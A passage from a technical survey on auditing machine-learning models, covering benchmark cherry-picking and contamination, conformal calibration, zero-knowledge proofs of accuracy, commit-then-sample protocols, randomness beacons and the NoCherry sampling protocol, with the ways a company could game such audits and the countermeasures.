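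With four datasets, a typical number in published work, six of the 13 methods (46%) come out best on at least one subset, and ten (77%) reach the top three. A paper could therefore truthfully report any of those six as the best method, and a reader would see only one of the 715 ways to choose four datasets from 13.

With three datasets, more than 54% of the methods can come first and 92% can make the top three. With six, 77% can still make the top three. Roque and colleagues estimate that going from three datasets to six makes naming the wrong method as best about 40% less likely.

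Methods with unstable rankings gain the most when someone chooses the test datasets. Two of the deep-learning methods, Informer and TCN, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset. Someone could still pick up to five datasets on which Informer looks best, or up to six for TCN. ETS, a classical method, shared the best median rank and was steadier, although it ranked 12th on one dataset.

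These percentages describe what a selective author could report, not how often authors report selectively. Roque and colleagues also use "cherry-picking" for random choices of a few unrepresentative datasets, so an author can mislead readers without intending to. The study also has no fresh data in the strict sense. It compares the chosen datasets with the full set of benchmarks, which is itself a selection from all the series that people want to forecast.

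As with redrawn samples, the cases inside each dataset may be perfectly random and the choice among datasets can still decide the result.

### Test sets rebuilt by outsiders

Outsiders can check a published score by building a new test set to match the old one. In 2019, Recht and colleagues did this for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by repeating the original collection procedure. Accuracy fell on the new photographs, but the ranking of the models barely changed, which makes harder photographs a likelier explanation than overfitting. GSM1k, from 2024, is a set of new arithmetic word problems commissioned to match GSM8K, a popular test of school mathematics. Some language models scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while others barely dropped. Differences in what the models had already seen explain this more easily than harder problems would.

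The difficulty of interpretation comes from a quantity that nobody can observe. Let $A_{\text{old}}$ and $A_{\text{new}}$ be a model's accuracy on the old and new sets, and let $A^{*}_{\text{old}}$ be the accuracy it would have had on the old set if nobody had trained or tuned it on those questions. Then

$$A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}} = \big(A_{\text{old}} - A^{*}_{\text{old}}\big) + \big(A^{*}_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}}\big).$$

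The first bracket is the gain from familiarity, and the second is the difference in difficulty between the sets. A rebuilt test measures only their sum. A drop of 10 points could come entirely from familiarity, entirely from difficulty, or from 15 points of familiarity partly offset by a new set that is 5 points easier.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) has this problem. It tests six models on 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and professional subjects. Each question is asked in its original wording, in a paraphrase, and in a form that refers to things indirectly. The design assumes that a model which reasons its way to the answer would score as well on the reworded versions as on the original. But an indirect question can be harder even for a person who has never seen the original, and with about 17 questions per subject, chance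 alone will move the subject scores by several points.

*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses control benchmarks to estimate the second bracket. A language model turns each old problem into a small program that produces new versions and computes the right answers. The new versions have different numbers, names or wording but require the same calculation. Sixteen models answered every problem, old and new, five times.

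On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, all 16 models scored lower on the rewritten problems than on the originals, and average accuracy fell from 84.5% to 70.3%. If the rewriting itself made problems harder, scores should have dropped on other test sets too. But scores rose by 0.35 points on GSM8K, which is widely circulated but easy, and stayed about level on Beyond-AIME, which is at least as hard as AIME but much less widely used. On AIME 2025, which had circulated for a shorter time, the drop was half as large as on AIME 2024.

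Familiarity is the most natural explanation of that pattern, though the controls are imperfect. GSM8K is so easy for these models that their scores might not drop even if the new versions were slightly harder. Of the 100 new Beyond-AIME items, 11 only restated the original, which would hide a small part of any drop. The confidence intervals treat the 16 models as the sample, but all 16 attempted the same 30 competition problems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 16 separate experiments would be.

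The study also contains a small binomial certificate. Six auditors with doctorates independently solved the new competition problems and found no wrong answers among the 209 generated versions. The formula from the insurer's case gives an upper limit of 1.4% on the rate of faulty items. Because versions of one problem share a program and could share a mistake, Cheng and colleagues also count each of the 149 problems only once, which raises the limit to 2.0%.

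A more direct approach is to test whether a model has memorized the old questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examines base models, which are language models not yet trained to act as assistants, on 20 benchmarks. Some models reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. When the evaluation gives no credit for such items, some models' scores fall substantially and the ranking changes.

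This method needs no second test set, so differences in difficulty between test sets do not affect the result. But a model might have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them, so giving no credit for them probably overcorrects. The method can also miss a leak, because a model that has seen a question may not be able to recite it.

### Conformal calibration sets

No published experiment seems to have measured coverage on fresh cases after a prover curated the conformal calibration set. The figure of 81% coverage after deleting the hardest tenth of calibration cases therefore comes from calculation. The closest work concerns altered inputs, as in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*. In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) perturb the calibration data as a defence. They find that coverage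 on attacked test cases changes monotonically with the strength of the calibration perturbation, so whoever sets that strength can raise or lower the coverage.

Two other studies, neither involving a prover, measure what happens when calibration data differ from the cases that follow. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), four language models answered questions alone and then again after seeing other participants' answers. Thresholds computed on the first round with a 90% target gave 90.0% coverage in that round, but coverage fell to 73.9% when all the other participants agreed on a wrong answer. With a 95% target, the shortfall was 8.6 points. With a 99% target, it disappeared, but only because the prediction sets had become too large to be useful.

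*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports a much larger drop in coverage. It tests five models that predict chronic kidney disease, with a 90% coverage target. On test patients from the source dataset, coverage ranged from 80% to 98%, and four of the five met the target. On patients from MIMIC-IV, a separate hospital database, coverage ranged from 21% to 25%.

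According to the deletion formula, a prover would have to delete the hardest 18% of the calibration cases to lower the actual coverage of a 90% certificate to 73.9%. To match the kidney models' coverage on the second group of patients, it would have to delete about three-quarters of the calibration cases.

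## Fixing the model before the test data are drawn

A model fitted to a known audit set, like the extreme model that Luck and colleagues built, can pass its audit with a valid zero-knowledge proof. The proof covers only the audit records, but the auditor wants to learn about the population.

### What a proof of accuracy covers

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presents an early general-purpose tool for proving a hidden model's test score. The developer converts the model into a circuit (a fixed list of simple arithmetic steps) and runs it on every item in a public test set. For each item, the tool produces a short proof linking the input, the output and a hash of the model's weights (the numbers set by training). The developer can publish all these proofs, which reveals every output, or combine them into one proof that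 reveals only the score.

A sound proof guarantees that the developer has weights with hash $H$ and that these weights score, say, 99% on dataset $S$, but the model could still get most of the population wrong. South and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could overfit a model to the benchmark and that the model would still pass every check. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines "verifiable testing" with the same limit, since it certifies only a score computed from the declared test set and the committed model.

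### Commit, sample, prove

Luck and colleagues propose a protocol in which the company commits to its model before it sees the test data:

1. The company computes a commitment to its model and sends it to the auditor.
2. The auditor draws $n$ fresh labelled cases at random from the population and sends them to the company.
3. The company gives a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model meets the agreed standard on those cases, such as no errors in 299.
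4. The auditor checks the proof and accepts or rejects the model.

To see why the order matters, let $B$ be the set of all models whose true error rate is above the limit. A company that commits first has to pick one model $h$ from $B$ and hope that it passes on a sample $S$ that nobody has drawn yet. Its chance of success is at most

$$\max_{h \in B}\, \Pr_S\big[h \text{ passes on } S\big].$$

For a 1% limit and 299 clean cases, this is 5%. If the company sees the sample first, it needs only one bad model that passes on that particular sample:

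$$\Pr_S\big[\text{some } h \in B \text{ passes on } S\big] = 1.$$

Such a model always exists. It can store the 299 right answers and refuse every other claim.

A larger public test set would not solve this at any practical size. A company that chooses its model after seeing the data gets, in effect, one attempt for every model it could have built. A file of a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, can hold any one of $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ different models. With that many attempts, the formula for repeated draws gives a requirement of about 69 million clean cases for a 1% claim at 95% confidence. Large language models are many thousands of times larger, so they would need far more cases.

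Luck and colleagues' theorem covers any property that an auditor can test on a sample, not only accuracy. It requires two bounds that hold for every possible model. A model with the property must fail on a random sample with probability at most $p_{\text{fnr}}$, and a model that violates a slightly looser version of the property must pass with probability at most $p_{\text{fpr}}$. The looser version is necessary because no finite sample can separate an error rate of 1.00% from one of 1.01%. Given these bounds, an honest company with a good model fails the audit with probability at most $p_{\text{fnr}}$, and a dishonest company with a bad model passes with probability at most about $p_{\text{fpr}}$, plus the tiny chance of fooling the proof system itself. The auditor learns nothing about the model except that it passed.

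If a commitment can open to only one model, step 1 determines the model and step 2 draws cases without regard to it, so each case is an independent trial in which the model errs with probability equal to its true error rate. With most practical commitments, opening one in two ways is infeasible but not impossible, so the proof has to cover a company that keeps several models ready and picks one after seeing the sample. In a thought experiment, we run the company's procedure on one sample and extract the model it used, then rewind to the moment after the commitment, draw a new sample and extract the model again. If the two models differ, the company has opened one commitment in two ways, which it can't feasibly do. If they are the same, that model has passed on a sample drawn after it was fixed, and a bad model does this with probability at most $p_{\text{fpr}}$.

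The protocol also makes secret redraws harder, because the auditor makes every draw and can count them. A company that fails may return with a new model, but the auditor can divide the permitted failure probability across the attempts. The count is reliable only if the company can't take its failed model to a second auditor who doesn't know about the first.

### How many cases an accuracy audit needs

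For accuracy, Luck and colleagues use a simple rule. The company claims a true error rate of at most $t$, and the auditor accepts if the observed error rate is at most $t + \delta$, where $\delta$ is now a margin of error and not a failure probability. Acceptance certifies a true error rate of at most $t + 2\delta$. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent draws can stray from its expected value, the chance of wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting is in each case at most

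$$2e^{-2n\delta^2}.$$

They suggest 10,000 cases with a margin of 0.02, or 40,000 cases with a margin of 0.01. Both give a failure probability of $2e^{-8}$, or about 0.0007. The table applies these settings to the insurer's claim of a 1% error rate and adds the Clopper–Pearson bound at the same failure probability. Since the proof reveals only that the model passed, the auditor has to compute that bound for the largest number of errors the rule allows.

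| Cases | Margin $\delta$ | Errors allowed | Certified by the rule | Clopper–Pearson bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 300 | 5.0% | 3.6% |
| 40,000 | 0.01 | 800 | 3.0% | 2.2% |

Hoeffding's inequality is loose here because it ignores the error rate. It has to hold even for a model that is wrong half the time, when error counts vary the most, and they vary much less at 1% or 5%. With an exact binomial calculation, about 660 claims with up to 16 errors allowed are enough to pass a model with a 1% error rate and reject one with a 5% error rate, at the same failure probabilities as the 10,000-case audit. The gap is wider for the insurer's original aim of certifying 1% at 95% confidence. Hoeffding's rule requires nearly 74,000 claims even if the company says its model is perfect ($t = 0$), whereas 299 are enough if the model makes no errors on them. The larger audit would, however,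 tolerate a few hundred errors.

An auditor can use the exact calculation without changing the protocol, since the theorem holds for any test whose two error probabilities are known. Luck and colleagues also work out bounds for fairness, measured as the gap between two groups' approval rates. The auditor accepts if the measured gap is at most $t + 2\delta$ and certifies that the true gap is at most $t + 4\delta$, with a failure probability of at most $4e^{-2n\delta^2}$, where $n$ is the number of cases in the smaller group.

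### What the proofs cost

The number of cases also determines how much computation step 3 takes, because the company has to prove what its model did on each one. In 2024, South and colleagues needed 2.9 seconds per case for a small random forest, so an insurer with a model of that size could have proved 299 decisions in under 15 minutes. Language models required far more computation. A tiny one with 250,000 parameters took 46 minutes for each token (word fragment) it produced, and the prover needed a 219-gigabyte key file. Checking that proof took less than three seconds.

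Proving has since become much faster. *Sable* (2026) compares systems by proving time per parameter and token, in picoseconds (trillionths of a second). zkLLM (2024) took 30.2 picoseconds on a model with 13 billion parameters, while Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75 on one with 32 billion. Some of that improvement comes from faster hardware, and Sable does not yet hide the weights. FlashProve hides them and takes 0.56 picoseconds per active parameter on one high-end graphics processor and 24 processor cores.

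At FlashProve's rate, a model with 32 billion active parameters would need about 18 seconds per 1,000 tokens. Auditing 299 cases of that length would take an hour and a half, and auditing 10,000 would take about two days. These figures are extrapolated, and longer inputs would take more time per token, but they weaken the judgement in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (April 2026) that proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters remain computationally prohibitive. That judgement concerned routine use on every application, which is more demanding than a single audit. For a single audit, expert labels may well cost more than the proofs.

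Hardware makes a large difference. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) ran a different system on 32 processor threads without a graphics card. That system took 104 seconds for 16 tokens on the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and 526 seconds on the largest version tested.

Committing to the model also takes computing time. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), it took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for a model with 13 billion, but a company only has to do it once per model. Every later proof must also show that the weights it used match the commitment. Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) found in *Artemis* that this check took more than 90% of the proving time for some larger models. Their method cut the overhead for VGG, an image-recognition network, from 11.5 times to 1.1 times.

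*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a faster check. The prover commits to all the intermediate values of a computation in 5.8 milliseconds, then opens only those along a sampled path. By comparison, zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. But opening the path reveals some of the model's weights, which the insurer wanted to keep secret.

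### Nine published schemes

Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes for certifying hidden models, mainly to see whether the company must commit to its model before it sees the audit data. They judged six to be at least partly vulnerable.

Three of the six schemes certify accuracy: one for decision trees, one for image-recognition networks (zkCNN) and one for a pipeline of classical methods (ezDPS). All three papers propose testing on public datasets, which the company could study before committing to a model, so Luck and colleagues call these schemes conditionally vulnerable. The cryptography needs little change, since each scheme can serve as step 3 of the new protocol if the auditor draws fresh cases after the commitment.

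In the other three, the company chooses the data itself. Confidential-PROFITT proves that a decision tree treats groups fairly on the company's training data, and assumes that the company commits to the real data. P2NIA has the company generate synthetic records from its training data and hand them over with the model's predictions, without any proof that the predictions came from the model. Confidential-DPproof certifies that the company trained its model with a method that protects individuals' privacy, so the certificate involves no test set.

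Three schemes withstand the attack. In one, by Kang and colleagues (2022), the company commits to its model and the customer commits to a test set, and both put down a deposit. The customer then reveals the test set, and the company must prove the promised accuracy or lose its deposit. Since both sides commit first, neither can adapt to the other. FairProof avoids test sets by giving each customer a fairness certificate for their own case, but it can't offer assurance before deployment. OATH checks fairness on the queries that customers actually send. Its additional check before deployment remains vulnerable if the company supplies the data.

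Even these three prove properties only of the cases they examine. Kang and colleagues put the steps in the right order four years before Luck and colleagues, but lacked the calculation that extends the result to the population. The survey picked its examples to illustrate the field, so six out of nine is not an estimate of how common the weakness is. The survey doesn't appear to favour its authors' own work, since Nicolas Papernot co-wrote both the survey and two of the three schemes it rates as vulnerable without qualification.

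### Limits of the protocol

The company receives the test cases in step 2 and can fit its next model to them, so each new version needs a new sample. An insurer that updates its model every week would need more than 15,000 freshly labelled claims a year, even if each audit used only 299. Luck and colleagues suggest two alternatives: auditing continuously on customers' queries, or hiding the audit data with secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a result without showing each other their inputs. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents Arc, an auditing system that uses secure multiparty computation and keeps the data and the model secret as long as at least one of the computing parties is honest.

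The certificate also covers only the committed model, and the company could deploy a different one. Arc gives each customer a receipt that links the training data, the model and the prediction, so that a later audit has to use the originals. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), the proof covers a committed model and an approved set of inputs, and the auditor must separately establish where the inputs came from and whether the deployed system is the audited one.

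Proving every decision may take too much computation, so South and colleagues propose that the company answer at once and prove a decision later only if a customer challenges it. Such a proof shows that the committed model gives the recorded answer, but not that this model produced it at the time, a difference that hardly matters to the customer.

By the same binomial formula, if the company passes all 299 challenges on randomly chosen decisions, the verifier has 95% confidence that at most 1% of all decisions differ from those of the committed model. If the model's certified error rate is 1%, the error rate in service is then at most 2%, with 90% confidence. This holds only if the company records its answers before it knows which ones customers will challenge, and if the audit sample represents the claims that arrive afterwards.

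Fixing the model before the data are drawn does not help with certificates about training data. A proof of training, as *ZKBoost* defines it, shows that the prover knows some dataset from which the stated algorithm produces the model. The prover chooses that dataset, and an auditor cannot replace it with a fresh sample, because the claim is about the data the prover actually used. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record with a personal key. The prover would then prove that every training record is signed by a different person, which would prevent it from inventing or duplicating records. They leave open how to do this efficiently and whether it would stop other kinds of forgery.

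The protocol depends most heavily on step 2, in which the auditor draws from the population. If the auditor draws 299 items at random from a public benchmark after the commitment, the certificate covers the model's error rate only on that benchmark, which the model may have memorised in full. The theorem also assumes an honest auditor. A customer who trusts neither side can't tell from the proof whether the auditor drew the cases at random or passed them to the company beforehand. In the insurer's case, the auditor has no claims to draw from because the company holds the only complete file. If the company compiles the list for the auditor, it can leave out the claims that its model gets wrong.

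## Random samples from private data, drawn with public randomness

A hospital with patient records, a developer with usage logs and the owner of a secret set of test questions are in the same position as the insurer. Each holds the only complete file and cannot publish it, and a sceptic has no reason to trust a sample that the holder picked. The holder can instead commit to the whole file and then open the part selected by a random value generated after the commitment.

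### Opening part of a committed file

Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, describe a protocol of this kind, called NoCherry. In the insurer's case, the basic steps are as follows:

1. The company hashes each claim together with a salt, a secret random string that it draws afresh for that claim.
2. It publishes the list of hashes, the number of claims it will open and the rule for choosing them.
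3. Everyone waits for a public random value that nobody could have known when the list appeared.
4. The rule turns the random value and the list into a selection, which anyone can recompute.
5. The company hands over the selected claims with their salts. The auditor hashes them, compares the results with the list and checks whether the model decided each claim correctly.

Without the salt, someone who knew most of a policyholder's details could hash every plausible claim until a hash matched one on the list. NoCherry's salts are 32 random bytes long, which makes this guessing infeasible.

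The auditor has to count a selected claim as a failure if the company does not open it. Otherwise the company could remove bad records from the sample by reporting them lost. Under the same rule, a listed entry with no claim behind it counts as a failure if selected.

Suppose that $k$ of the $n$ committed claims are bad and the company must open $m$. A claim can be bad because the model decided it wrongly, because the company invented it or because the company cannot open it. The probability that the sample contains at least one bad claim is

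$$P = 1 - \binom{n-k}{m}\Big/\binom{n}{m},$$

where the fraction is the share of all possible samples that miss every bad claim. With 1,000 claims, 100 opened and ten bad, $P$ is 0.65, so the company escapes with probability 0.35. With 50 bad claims, as a model with a 5% error rate would typically produce, it escapes about once in 223 draws. A single bad claim escapes nine times in ten.

Opening claims at random is therefore a good way to find widespread faults but often misses a handful. The size of the file matters little if the company opens the same share of it. Ten bad claims in 10,000, with 1,000 opened, also go undetected with probability 0.35. All these figures assume that the auditor recognises every bad claim that is opened. If the auditor recognises only four in five, ten bad claims in 1,000 go undetected about 43% of the time.

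### What a clean sample certifies

An auditor does not know $k$ and wants an upper limit on it. As with the Clopper–Pearson bound, the limit is the largest value at which a clean sample would still have had probability $\delta$:

$$\bar{k} = \max\Big\{\, k : \binom{n-k}{m}\Big/\binom{n}{m} \ge \delta \Big\}.$$

If the company opens 100 of 1,000 claims and all are good, $\bar{k}$ is 28 at 95% confidence, so at most 2.8% of the committed claims are bad. Any bad claims must be among the 900 unopened ones, where they could make up as much as 3.1%. If one of the 100 opened claims is bad, $\bar{k}$ rises to 44.

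The binomial formula would give 2.95% for the clean sample. The exact limit is slightly lower because the company opens each claim only once, so each clean claim opened leaves fewer that could be faulty. The difference grows as the sample covers more of the file. To certify a limit of 1%, the auditor needs 238 clean claims from a file of 1,000, 291 from a file of 10,000, or 299 from an unlimited population.

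When an auditor opens a fixed share of a file, the limit on the number of bad claims hardly depends on the file's size. If the auditor opens 10% of the claims and finds no faults, the limit is 28 bad claims whether the file holds 1,000 claims or 100,000. In the larger file that is only 0.03%, but the auditor has to review 10,000 claims to establish it.

The bound covers the committed file but not the model's future errors, because the company could have fitted its model to these claims before publishing the list. If the file records the decisions the company actually made last year, the auditor can apply the bound to those decisions.

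### Who could predict or bias the draw

Neither side must be able to predict or control the random value. *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, explains that a producer who can predict the sample can falsify everything outside it, and that an auditor who secretly controls the sample can, with an insider's help, find too many faults or too few.

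The table compares two randomness beacons with older ways of drawing a sample. NIST has run one since 2013. The other, drand, belongs to the League of Entropy, a group of organisations.

| Source of the random value | Who could predict or bias it | Who can recheck it later |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier's own coins | The verifier | Nobody else |
| Dice thrown in public | Whoever supplies or throws the dice | Only people who watched |
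| A lottery | The lottery's operator | Anyone, from the published result |
| Ethereum's block randomness | The last few block proposers | Anyone |
| NIST's beacon | NIST, or an intruder in its systems | Anyone, from signatures and hashes |
| drand | A majority of its nodes could predict it, but not bias it | Anyone, from signatures |

The verifier can use its own randomness if nobody else needs convincing. TRUCE, a system for private benchmarks, lets the auditor sample the items, but Karamuk and colleagues point out that third parties cannot recheck that selection. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* project also aims to protect honest auditors from accusations of biasing the selection.

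Blockchains regularly produce unpredictable values, but the computers that add the blocks may be able to influence them. Ethereum's source, RANDAO, mixes in a contribution from each block proposer in turn. The last proposer can see the result in advance and skip its turn if it prefers the result without its contribution. A company allied with that proposer can therefore choose the better of two draws, which raises the chance that ten bad claims in 1,000 go undetected from 0.35 to 0.57. Karamuk and colleagues rule out RANDAO for this reason.

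NIST's beacon posts 512 random bits every minute. Each value carries a timestamp, a signature and the hash of the previous value, so, as NIST notes, even the source cannot alter an old value undetected. But the operator could still have known a value early, or generated several and published the one it liked. Kelsey and colleagues treat both as intrusion scenarios and suggest combining beacons. Each beacon commits in one output to a random number that it reveals in the next, so no operator can choose its number after seeing the others'. The combined value is then unpredictable if at least one operator is honest. Kelsey and colleagues' reference is a draft that NIST was still developing in January 2025.

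drand spreads the work over many operators. Each node holds a share of a secret signing key, and a majority of the nodes must contribute to sign the number of the current round. The random value is the hash of that signature. Only one valid signature exists for each round, so colluding nodes cannot choose among outcomes. According to drand's *Security Model*, however, an attacker who controls enough nodes can compute every future value. In October 2023, as Romailler (2023), in *quicknet is live on the League of Entropy mainnet*, reports, "enough" meant 12 of 22 nodes. An insurer in league with those 12 would know the sample before it committed, and nothing in the public record would show it.

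An attacker can also try to knock drand's nodes offline. That can halt the beacon and delay an audit, or let the attacker see a value shortly before everyone else does. Seeing the value early is little help to a company that must register its list before the round is due, because honest nodes don't release their parts of the signature until the round is due. drand's status page showed no downtime in the 90 days up to late February 2026.

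*Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree et al., 2024) describes CURBy, a randomness beacon that divides the job among several institutions. NIST supplies raw data from a quantum physics experiment, the University of Colorado processes them, and drand contributes a final seed. The university commits to the data and the method before the seed exists. Over the first 40 days, 7,434 of 7,454 attempts produced a value, usually in three and a half to five and a half minutes, which is easily fast enough for an audit.

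Even a perfect source of randomness does not help if the company can choose the value afterwards. NIST's beacon emits 525,600 values a year, one in each pulse, and about 2,350 of them would give a company with 50 bad claims in 1,000 a sample containing no bad claims. Kelsey and colleagues therefore advise users to publish a statement beforehand that names the pulse, the list, the selection program and what happens if the beacon fails. The seed for the draw is a hash of that statement combined with the pulse. Anyone who has not published a statement should at least use a default time, if possible noon on the first of the month, which leaves only 12 values a year to choose from.

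### How NoCherry fixes the time of the commitment

NoCherry uses drand's quicknet network, which publishes a random value every three seconds. At that speed, the auditor needs good evidence that the list existed before the value was published. If the company could backdate its list, it could wait for the value and then arrange the claims so that the sample would pass.

NoCherry has the company send its signed list to several independent registration servers, because a single timestamping service would work only for people who trust it. Each server records the time, waits for the random value, computes the selection and returns a signed receipt. The servers receive only the salted hashes, not the claims. The auditor decides in advance which servers must supply receipts.

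The servers don't communicate, so they could disagree about which random value to use. A list that arrives just before a beacon round at one server may arrive just after it at another. If each server used the next round, the company would get two samples and could show the better one.

NoCherry prevents this by having the company sign an anchor round, which is the current beacon round at the time of signing. Every server must then use the beacon value from two rounds later. If the company anchors its list to round 1,000, the servers use the value from round 1,002 to draw the sample. A server accepts the list only if round 1,002 is more than one second away by its own clock. If the list arrives too late, the server must refuse it and may not use a later round instead. The company has between two and five seconds to get the list to all the servers.

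Karamuk and colleagues tested the rule using the live beacon and three servers running on a local machine, with arrival times staggered by up to three seconds. Without an anchor, the servers disagreed on which round to use in 211 of 420 trials, and in 208 of those the two rounds gave different samples. With an anchor, the servers accepted 807 of 1,890 submissions and never disagreed. Most of the refusals came from trials in which the list was deliberately submitted late.

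The deadline causes some honest submissions to fail. When the company's software used its own clock to choose the anchor, 126 of 140 lists reached all three servers in time. When it got the latest round from a public relay, only 39 of 70 did, because the relay often lagged. These tests did not include long-distance network delays or servers whose clocks drift apart, so more submissions could fail in a real deployment.

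The protocol's guarantee assumes that the hash function and signatures are secure and that any colluding beacon nodes are too few to predict the draw. It also assumes that at least one required server reports its registration times honestly, from a clock within a second of the beacon's schedule. A dishonest server can backdate a list and issue a normal-looking receipt, but the attack works only if every required server takes part. The paper sketches arguments for its security claims but does not fully prove them.

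The protocol requires little computation. For 100,000 items on a laptop, creating the salted list takes 200 milliseconds and signing it takes 85. Checking a receipt takes 119 milliseconds when the protocol selects a fixed number of items, and 239 when it selects each item independently. Checking the openings of 10,000 selected items adds 316 or 454 milliseconds, respectively. The list takes up about 67 bytes per item, or 6.7 megabytes. Hashing the underlying records takes longer if they are large, about 25 seconds for 10 gigabytes.

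Expert review costs far more than any of this. If the company opens 10% of 100,000 claims, experts have to judge 10,000 decisions. An auditor who only wants to certify that the error rate is at most 1% can ask for about 299 claims, or 0.3% of the file. A smaller sample also protects privacy, because repeated audits expose more and more of the file. Ten independent audits that each open 10% would expose about 65% of it.

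### Repeated and abandoned draws

A fair beacon doesn't stop the company from committing more than once. If the company reorders the claims or draws new salts, the list has a different hash, and the same random value then selects a different sample. The company can register $g$ lists and show the auditor only one whose sample is clean. This grinding succeeds with probability $1 - P^{g}$, by the earlier formula for repeated draws. For ten bad claims in 1,000, registering five lists instead of one raises the chance of escape from 0.35 to 0.88. A company with 50 bad claims needs about 223 lists on average to get a clean sample, and it can register all of them for the same beacon round.

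NoCherry limits grinding by requiring servers to register only one list under each name. A name consists of the company's public key, the name of a series and a number within it, such as "2026 claims audit, number 1". The auditor fixes the name beforehand and requires receipts for the same list from every chosen server. One honest server among them is enough, because it will sign only one list under that name, so no other list can collect a full set of receipts.

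The company could still abandon an unfavorable draw. It can compute its sample as soon as the random value appears, before the auditor has seen any receipts. If the sample contains a bad claim, the company can say that a server failed to respond and ask to start again under a new name. The excuse is plausible because, even in the best test setting, 14 of 140 lists failed to reach every server in time.

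The auditor must therefore ask the servers directly what they hold under the agreed name. If any of them has a list signed by the company, the audit has taken place, and the company must produce the receipts and openings or fail. The auditor may agree to a new name only if every required server answers and none has a list under the old one. Even an honest company fails if one server misses its submission and another registers it. Using a later beacon round would give submissions more time and make such failures rarer.

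A company can get around the rule if the auditor accepts any name or key, since it can create new keys at will. To prevent this, Karamuk and colleagues plan to admit only one invited participant per institution when they deploy their system for a video benchmark. The number of attempts matters less when the auditor knows it. If the auditor openly allows five draws and divides the 5% failure probability among them, a clean sample of 100 from 1,000 limits the number of bad claims to 42, compared with 28 for a single draw.

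Hidden attempts also weaken the threat of a penalty. Suppose the company gains a certain amount if one bad claim goes undetected and pays a fine if the auditor finds it. With 10% of the file opened, the fine must be at least nine times the gain to make cheating unprofitable. With five hidden attempts, the auditor finds the claim only if all five samples contain it, which happens once in 100,000 cases. The fine must then be at least 99,999 times the gain, which no regulator could impose. Both figures assume that the company cares only about its average profit.

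### Records missing from the list

If the model decided 50 of 1,000 claims wrongly and the company left all 50 off the list, the company could follow the protocol exactly, open all of the other 950 and still pass.

This is the deletion attack carried out before the commitment, and no source of randomness can detect it. Karamuk and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only the committed set and, as election audits do, leave other procedures to establish that the set is complete. The gap matters more for an insurer, whose claim is about all its customers, than for a benchmark owner who wants to show that a private test contains few faulty questions. The benchmark owner's claim is only about the test, and a question left out of the test is not part of it.

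NoCherry's list discloses how many items it contains, so an auditor can first check the count. If the insurer has reported 1,000 claims to its regulator, a list of 950 is too short. The insurer would have to invent 50 claims to reach 1,000, and a sample of 100 would contain at least one of them with probability 0.996. The auditor could then find that the claim was invented by telephoning the supposed policyholder.

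The auditor can also check for missing claims by collecting evidence of claims from other sources, such as repair invoices, bank payments and complaints, and asking the company to open the matching entries on the list. If 59 randomly chosen claims all appear there, the auditor can certify with 95% confidence, by the binomial formula, that at most 5% are missing. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 claims.

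The auditor can combine this result with the clean sample of 100 from 1,000, which limited the bad share of the list to 2.8%. In the worst case the model decided every missing claim wrongly, so the error rate over the whole population is at most

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.028 = 7.7\%,$$

with 90% confidence, since either of the two limits may fail. The uncertainty about missing claims accounts for most of the total.

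Such a calculation requires the outside records to be a random sample of all claims, which they seldom are. Bank payments, for example, leave out every claim the insurer refused. If the model's errors are mostly wrongful refusals, an auditor who works from payments will find every paid claim on the list and miss the deleted refusals. Complaints would be a better source for these cases, but many people whose claims are wrongly refused never complain.

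Continuous logging requires the company to commit to each claim on the day it arrives, before anyone knows the right decision, so the company can't wait to see which claims its model got wrong and drop those. It can still guess which ones the model will get wrong. If the 10% of claims on which the model is least confident contain half its errors, leaving them out of the log makes a true error rate of 5% appear to be 2.8%.

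A log also has to resist later editing. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so changing an old entry changes every later hash. But a company that holds the only copy can rebuild the chain. Kavuri and colleagues prevent this in their beacon by having several parties include one another's hashes in their own chains, so anyone who rewrites one chain would have to rewrite the others too. An insurer could post the latest hash of its claims log to such a network every day. NoCherry has a mode for items that arrive one at a time, in which the random value selects each item with a fixed probability. The numbering within a named series lets the auditor look for gaps, as long as the servers list every entry.

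The prover cannot omit anything unnoticed if someone else has fixed the list in advance. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies commit-then-sample to a provider that trains a model for a customer. Before training starts, the customer publishes the number of training steps and the length of the intervals they are divided into. The provider trains the model and commits to a record of every interval, and a committee then repeats the training for a random selection of intervals. The customer knows how many intervals there should be, so it would notice if one were missing.

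An insurer has no such schedule, because its customers decide when to claim. The closest equivalent is to give each customer a numbered receipt from the log when the claim comes in. A customer whose claim is missing from the committed list can then prove the omission, but customers, or someone acting for them, must check the list to notice it.

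## What a verifier can still accept from the prover

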